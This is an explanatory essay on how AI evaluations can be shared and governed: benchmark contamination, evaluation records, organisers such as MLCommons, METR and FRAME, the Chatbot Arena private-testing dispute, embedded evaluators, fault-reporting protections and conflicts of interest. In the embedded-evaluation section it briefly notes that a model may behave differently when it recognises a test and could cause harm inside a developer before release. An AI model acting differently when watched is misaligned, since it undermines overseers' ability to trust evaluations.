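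Tests still need upkeep after they are accepted into the collection. Whenever someone changes the code, a person has to repeat the manual checks, although the maintainers hope to automate them. A bug in a popular shared scorer also affects everyone who uses it. They would all get the same wrong score, though, so rankings would be more reliable than the MMLU rankings produced with separate programs.

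### Results from the community

Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) announced a system that combines common test instructions with open reporting. Each benchmark's page contains instructions based on Inspect's format, and anyone can propose a score for any model. The score appears with a "community" label even before the model's developer responds. The developer can close the proposal or hide the result, so someone may have run a test even if no score appears.

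A submission to Hugging Face needs only the dataset, the task and the score, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. A converter can add a link to the full Every Eval Ever record, and it flags any conflict with a score already on the model's page. People choosing a model can then see the score there and follow the link for details. However, the link is optional, and the converter initially handled only four benchmarks.

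### Open tests and secret ones

Publishing a test lets others check it, but it also lets the questions get into training data. This is called *leakage* or *contamination*. If a share c of the questions has leaked, a model that remembers all of those answers scores

c + (1 − c)a

where a is its accuracy on questions it hasn't seen. With 30% leaked and a true accuracy of 70%, the score is 79%. Agents that can search the web don't even need to have trained on the questions, because they may find the answers during the test.

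A *held-out test set* avoids this as long as it stays secret. But outsiders can't check it for wrong answers, or notice if the software cuts off every reply at the first line break, so they have to trust whoever keeps it.

Evaluators can use both kinds, for example by randomly dividing 1,000 questions into a public half and a secret half. If the model above scores 79% on the public half and 70% on the secret half, leakage is a likely explanation, because the nine-point gap is larger than the margin of error of about 5.4 points. If only 10% of the public questions had leaked, the expected gap would be three points, which evaluators could easily miss.

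Keeping questions secret is also difficult when another company hosts the model, because that company receives every question. Epoch AI notes that developers' own services often protect data less well than independent hosts do, so an evaluator may avoid the developers' services for a private test. But the independent hosts produced many of the errors described above. A contract that forbids the host from storing or training on the questions would help, although the evaluator may be unable to verify that the host complies.

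With *controlled access*, the test's owner either runs it and releases only the scores or lets approved evaluators use it under agreed conditions. Abbas and colleagues found no standard way to arrange this, and that owners' differing restrictions made it hard to add results on private tests to a shared collection. They want a single trusted procedure.

Records can still help when tests are secret. Every Eval Ever can store a *hash* of each question and its answer. A hash is a short code that changes if the text changes, and recovering a long text from it is impractical. Two evaluators could compare hashes to confirm that they used the same questions without publishing them. This would have revealed that the questions in the HELM test differed even though their numbers matched.

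*Rotation* limits the damage from leakage by replacing questions regularly. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its leaderboard after models began to reach human performance and some showed signs of contamination. Replacing everything at once means that new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. A group of shops with 500 secret questions could instead replace 100 every three months and use the other 400 to compare new results with old ones. It could publish the retired questions, after removing customers' details, so that outsiders could check them for mistakes.

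### A record for the refund assistant

Suppose the shop has tested the version of its assistant that only answers questions, and wants other shops to be able to use the result. Its record might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry | Available in current formats? |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model name and version, version 12 of the instructions, card-number filter, access to order records, no payment tool | The model has its own fields; the rest is optional or free text |
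| Users | Online customers in Britain, a fifth of them writing in a second language | No |
| Mix of cases | 30% routine and 70% disputes, estimated from March's chats | No |
| Rules | 14-day returns, rules file of 1 March, British consumer law | No |
| Human oversight | Staff can take over from 9 to 5 on weekdays | No |
| Test | 500 secret questions from old emails, with answers by two experienced employees | Partly: the dataset and number of questions |
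| Scoring | Wrong amount, wrong deadline or missing cost counts as a failure; a language model grades, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity | Partly: the metric and the grading model, but no field for the grader's error rates |
| Result | 143 of 150 routine questions and 210 of 350 disputes correct | Yes |
| Cost of an error | About £5 for routine questions and £60 for disputes | No |
| Decision | Launch for routine questions; send disputes to staff | No |
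| Expiry | Retest after any change to the model, instructions or rules | No |

In this table, "No" means that neither Every Eval Ever nor Evaluation Cards has a dedicated field. Evaluation Cards do include a benchmark's languages, subject areas and intended users, but these describe the test, not the setting where someone uses the system. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave out whether a score is good enough for a deployment, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. Evaluation Cards record contamination only as free text, though Reuel and colleagues plan to add a dedicated field.

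The shop could put its missing entries into Every Eval Ever's fields for additional details. A person could read them there, but a program couldn't reliably find every test where most cases were disputes, because each shop might describe its cases differently.

A July 2026 discussion in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* shows that the format still needs work. One contributor wanted a mandatory field for the "type of deployment", but this meant whether the model runs through a developer interface or on local computers, not the setting where it is used. The format also didn't yet support systems that use several models. If the shop split its assistant into agents running on different models, it would have no standard way to record which model did what.

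With the full record, a second shop that has the same rules but gets 60% routine questions can estimate its own accuracy:

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%

If it had only the first shop's overall score of 71%, it might reject an assistant that would suit it.

The hardest part may be getting people to fill in the fields. Software can copy the temperature from a log, but someone has to write down who the customers are and when staff are available, and contributors already leave most optional fields empty. A short list of required entries would probably work better than the whole table. It could start with the mix of cases, the rules, the human oversight and the version of the system, because a second shop can't apply the result without them. The first shop can copy much of this from its context brief if it has already written one for its own evaluation.

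## Who could run shared evaluations, and on what terms?

Shops that want to test their assistants together have to agree on who pays, who chooses the questions, who sees the chats and who may publish the results. Larger projects have settled these matters in very different ways.

### Four kinds of organiser

| Organiser | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who sees private data | Who can publish |
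|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute | Its staff, under agreements with developers | The institute, usually without confidential or dangerous details |
| Industry consortia, such as MLCommons | Mostly member companies | Working groups of members and outside experts | The consortium, which keeps the secret questions | The consortium |
| Independent non-profits, such as METR | Mostly donors | The evaluator, within the access it can negotiate | The evaluator's staff | The evaluator, though a developer may be able to redact |
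| Community projects, such as Weval | Donors, and volunteers with their time | Anyone who contributes a test | Usually nobody, since most tests use public models | The project and its contributors |

Government institutes can test confidential models without depending on AI companies for money. The UK and US institutes test some models before release under voluntary agreements. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of institutes that runs joint tests. Members don't always have an equal say. In one joint test, Kenya supplied tasks but did not set the scoring. An institute's work also depends on its government's priorities. In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more weight on national security and American competitiveness.

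NIST, which houses that centre, started a broader testing programme called AITE in 2026. CDO Magazine reports that the programme supplies common datasets, scoring methods and metrics, and that anyone who accepts the rules can take part. Developers submit their models voluntarily, and NIST does not show them the test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

MLCommons is a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts on 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm. Half are for practice and half stay hidden for official tests. Most grades depend on how a system compares with a reference. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts, a system with a rate between 1% and 3% earns a "Good". An "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1%. These grades are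 easy to compare, but a shop can't use them to find out whether a model will misquote its returns policy.

Companies that help write a test know a lot about the models, but they also have an interest in how hard the test is. They influence public standards too. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, draws on member firms' expertise to advise NIST on a standard for testing AI. NIST can ignore the advice, but few customers or small companies have staff who could write a competing submission.

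Community projects are much easier to join. Weval, from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, lets anyone write prompts and describe what a good answer should contain. The platform runs the prompts on many models and uses language models to grade the answers. A consumer charity could use it to publish 30 questions about British refund rights without asking anyone's permission. But the results would cover only the models, not the instructions and filters that a particular shop adds to them.

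Humane Intelligence, another non-profit, organises red teaming by the public. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, it helped run an event at which 2,244 people tested eight language models in more than 17,000 conversations. A crowd that size can find problems that a small team of engineers would miss. As with other red teaming, though, the share of attempts that succeed is weak evidence of how often problems occur in ordinary use.

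### FRAME's proposal

None of these organisers regularly watches large numbers of ordinary people use the same commercial system. Schwartz and Waters propose to do this through FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, which grew out of a working group that Humane Intelligence started in 2024.

Its *testing sandbox* would have thousands of people work through realistic tasks online. Software would record whether they used the AI, overrode it or gave up, and participants would describe what happened in their own words. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same scenarios. People and a language model would then label both sets of sessions using the same criteria.

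Some invented results for the refund assistant show why FRAME wants all four sets of labels:

| Share of sessions that failed | Human labels | Language model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted sessions | 5% | 5% |
| Sessions with people | 15% | 8% |

The human labels show that failures triple when people, rather than scripts, are used to test the assistant. The language model grader agrees with the human labels on the scripted tests but misses nearly half of the failures in the tests with people. A shop that checked the grader only on scripts would therefore trust it too much.

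A *metrics hub* would turn such records into regular indicators, including how much rework a system creates and which groups need extra effort to get the same result. FRAME plans to publish some headline figures and license the detailed ones to sponsors.

Sponsors would pay for trials and help design the scenarios. They would not have to share their records, because FRAME would recreate their workflows with stand-in tasks and suitable participants, such as qualified nurses. If a trial cost £120,000, twelve shops could share it for £10,000 each. However, participants with no money at stake may be less willing than real customers to argue hard for a £60 refund, or to lie to get one they aren't owed. Each shop could check for this by calculating a figure such as its rate of disputed refunds and sharing only that with FRAME.

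So far FRAME has a host, a leadership team and a design. Virginia State University's *FRAME* names three leaders and includes an open call for members, who must contribute work and renew their membership each year. The white paper describes the sandbox and the hub as under development and leaves the exact formulas for later. Neither document reports trial results, so the claim that central panels would make this kind of testing fast and repeatable is still untested.

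FRAME promises a strict firewall between sponsors and its scientific work. Sponsors may pose questions and fund studies, while the university's policies govern the methods, the analysis and the decision to publish. This would stop a sponsor from suppressing a bad result, but a sponsor can still avoid one by leaving out the question that would reveal it. For example, a shop might pay to find out how much staff time its assistant saves and never ask how many customers the assistant wrongly refuses. FRAME could prevent this by including the same few questions about harm to users in every trial.

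### Unequal access to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The ranking assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A 100-point lead means that A should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from two million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the version they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in early 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the study began after one of Cohere's own models seemed to be getting too few votes.

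Private testing can raise a score by luck alone. If a developer submits N identical copies and keeps the best result, the average gain is

gain = c × s

Here s is the standard error of one score, and c rises with N, from 0.56 for two copies to 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With a typical margin of error of 20 points, s is about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points. Singh and colleagues tested two copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

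LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed how much this matters. It said the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so nothing suggested a real difference. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a developer can pick the luckier of two equally good results. LMArena had a stronger objection to the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which has a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. The formula shows that the gain is proportional to s, the spread of scores, which the researchers chose themselves. LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

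New votes remove the luck, but they don't make up for unequal numbers of attempts. When versions really differ, a developer with 27 attempts is more likely to find one that Arena's voters like, and its advantage will last. LMArena approves of this because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also said every developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. But Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, and a policy open to everyone still favours companies with many versions to test.

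The two sides also disagreed about how much data different models had received. Singh and colleagues estimated that proprietary models had received 61.4% of it, with Google and OpenAI each getting about a fifth of the total. LMArena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Most of this dispute is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding models whose weights anyone can download brings it to 38.6%.

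Such data can help a developer train for the test. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge. The experiment is good evidence that the data is valuable, but not that any developer gained as much on Arena itself.

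Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 removed without notice. Arena also marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But developers can still test several versions privately and withdraw them, and the policy states no limit on the number. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap private versions, for example at three at a time.

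### Who can look inside a company, and what can they publish?

Arena's voters need only a browser, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a developer is managing severe risks needs much more.

| Access | Example | What the evaluator can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The tests of chatbots on voting questions | What users see |
| Version before release | OpenAI's outside testers since GPT-4 | What the model can do, while there is still time to act on it |
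| Internal models and private information | METR's risk report of early 2026 | The model's written reasoning, and how the company uses and monitors it |
| Access like an employee's | METR's team at Anthropic since October 2026 | Training and decisions as they happen |

For the second kind, outside teams apply their own methods to early versions, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model comes too late for some risks. A model could cause harm inside the company months before release. Safety also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do this kind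 of work itself, but the first two reasons hold whoever does the testing.

Access often comes with limits on publishing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public details could appear in the public report.

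In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work there and that METR would publish the results. The team's six members have company equipment and desks in the office. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to remove sensitive information.

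The first assessment under these terms was the November assessment, from which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that evidence had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redactions, because readers know where they are relying on METR's word. But they still can't check the reasoning, and a second evaluator with the same access might have interpreted the evidence differently.

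OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, and companies to admit several evaluating organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. One reason to have several evaluators is that one may catch a problem another misses. If each has a 30% chance of missing a serious problem, three who work independently will all miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If they use the same tests and talk to the same employees, the chance that all three miss it could stay close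 to 30%.

Access is also of little use without time, money and influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly whether each one holds.

An evaluator of the refund assistant needs far less. A copy of the live system, the shop's instructions and rules, and a sample of chats with names removed would be enough for most purposes. Working on site at the model's supplier would add almost nothing.

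### Protection for people who find faults

Outsiders find many faults by testing AI systems uninvited. A customer who discovers that a shop's AI assistant will refund goods nobody bought may have broken the shop's terms of use by trying it. The shop could close her account or threaten to sue, so she might reasonably decide not to report the fault.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and many other researchers, proposes measures borrowed from software security. Testers would follow common rules of good faith and report faults on a standard form. Developers would run reporting programmes that cover a wide range of faults, and promise not to punish people who keep to the rules. A central body would pass reports on to everyone whose system might have the same fault. If a fault comes from the underlying model, the model's supplier and other companies that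 use it need to know.

The promise would have to rule out both lawsuits and account closures, since a tester who loses access can't finish the work. It would also need limits. For instance, a tester might be allowed to trigger one false refund of £1 if they report it within a day, but not to read other customers' orders or publish the flaw before the shop can fix it. A promise from the shop alone would not be enough, because the model's supplier has its own terms.

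### Confidentiality, pay and appeals

When a test and a model are both secret, neither owner wants to give theirs to the other. They can run the test on a computer that neither controls alone and that releases only the scores. For the shops, a trusted university could run each assistant on the secret questions and delete the transcripts after an agreed period for appeals. Deleting them also limits the damage if someone breaks in, which matters more for chats with names and addresses than for invented questions.

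Organisers need to recruit people who know the subject, as the Singapore pilot showed, and to pay them. A project that relies on volunteers will mostly hear from people with spare time and an interest in AI. The shops' test needs input from customers who write in a second language and staff who deal with angry callers, and few of them will give up an evening unpaid. Arena has collected more than ten million votes from people who get free use of the models in return. It also sells analysis of its users' judgments, and The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put the revenue at $100 million a year.

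Organisers also make mistakes, so a tested company needs a way to object before others act on the result. The shops could give each company two weeks to check its transcripts, have someone outside the project rule on disputes, and publish the company's reply beside the score. But a company should not be able to delete a correct result, or everyone else would see only the good ones. The argument over Arena took place in a paper and a blog post, and no neutral party could examine the private scores and settle it.

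### Can an evaluator take money from the companies it tests?

Developers have the most money for testing and the most to gain from favourable results. Arena's customers include the labs it ranks. Customers pay for what they use, without a long-term subscription, so an unhappy lab could stop buying. Arena's investors also expect growth. In October 2026 they valued it at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). None of this shows that Arena favours its customers, and its published voting data would make crude favouritism fairly easy to detect. It would be harder for outsiders to tell if Arena kept a rule because customers liked it.

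*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledged that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum letter said that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a business partnership in December 2025 that included training about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. By the letter's standard, Accenture is a poor choice to evaluate Anthropic independently, though it may still be good at finding faults for Anthropic to fix.

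The audits of the energy company Enron are a warning for shared AI evaluations. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen was licensed and well known, but it approved accounts that hid huge debts. Refusing payments that depend on the result would not have been enough to make Andersen independent, because it also stood to lose the other work.

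It would be better for companies to pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluators. The twelve shops could do this through their trade association, which would pay the same fee whatever the result. This would cost no more than hiring evaluators separately, but each shop would have to accept an evaluator it did not pick.

### Common tests or local ones?

Shops can compare results if they all use the same test, but that test may leave out what matters most to one of them. For example, a shop that sells made-to-measure suits has disputes that a bookshop never has. Weval's contributors can write tests for such cases, while AILuminate works only because everyone takes the same test.

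Each shop might run 300 common questions and add 100 of its own, and publish the two scores separately. Only the common score would support a ranking. The local score would help the shop decide whether to launch. A local question that turns out to matter at other shops could be added to the common set the following year. The association would have to keep the common set small, because every shop will want to add questions about its own concerns.

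### Should testing be compulsory?

Voluntary tests attract systems that are likely to do well. Imagine twenty suppliers whose assistants fail in 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 20% of conversations. If only the ten best take part, the average published failure rate is 5.5%, compared with 10.5% for the whole market. Buyers could treat a missing score as a bad sign, which would push more suppliers to take part. But that works only if buyers know the test exists and suppliers have no other good reason to stay away, such as a high fee.

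Compulsory testing closes that gap but has drawbacks. A legal requirement is slow to change, so developers may end up preparing for an outdated test, and a fixed fee is a heavier burden for a small firm than for a large one. Whether testing is compulsory should probably depend on the stakes. A developer whose model might help people attack computer networks exposes strangers to a risk they never agreed to, and buyers' choices won't protect them. The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them. For a refund assistant, where the usual harm is £60 and the customer can complain, a voluntary scheme with published results seems enough.

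### Should evaluators need a licence?

A licence could keep out testers who are incompetent or can't protect secrets. It would also let established firms shut out competitors, and let whoever grants the licences exclude awkward critics. A customer who finds a false refund by accident will never have a licence, nor will most of the people who write tests for Weval.

The rules for evaluators should depend on the work they do. Anyone should be free to test a public product in good faith. Evaluators who read customers' chats should have to show that they can keep the chats safe, and those who test whether an unreleased model can break into a network need strict vetting, because a leak could do serious harm. A licence would show only that an evaluator is qualified, so buyers would still need to see who paid for the test and what the evaluator had to leave out.
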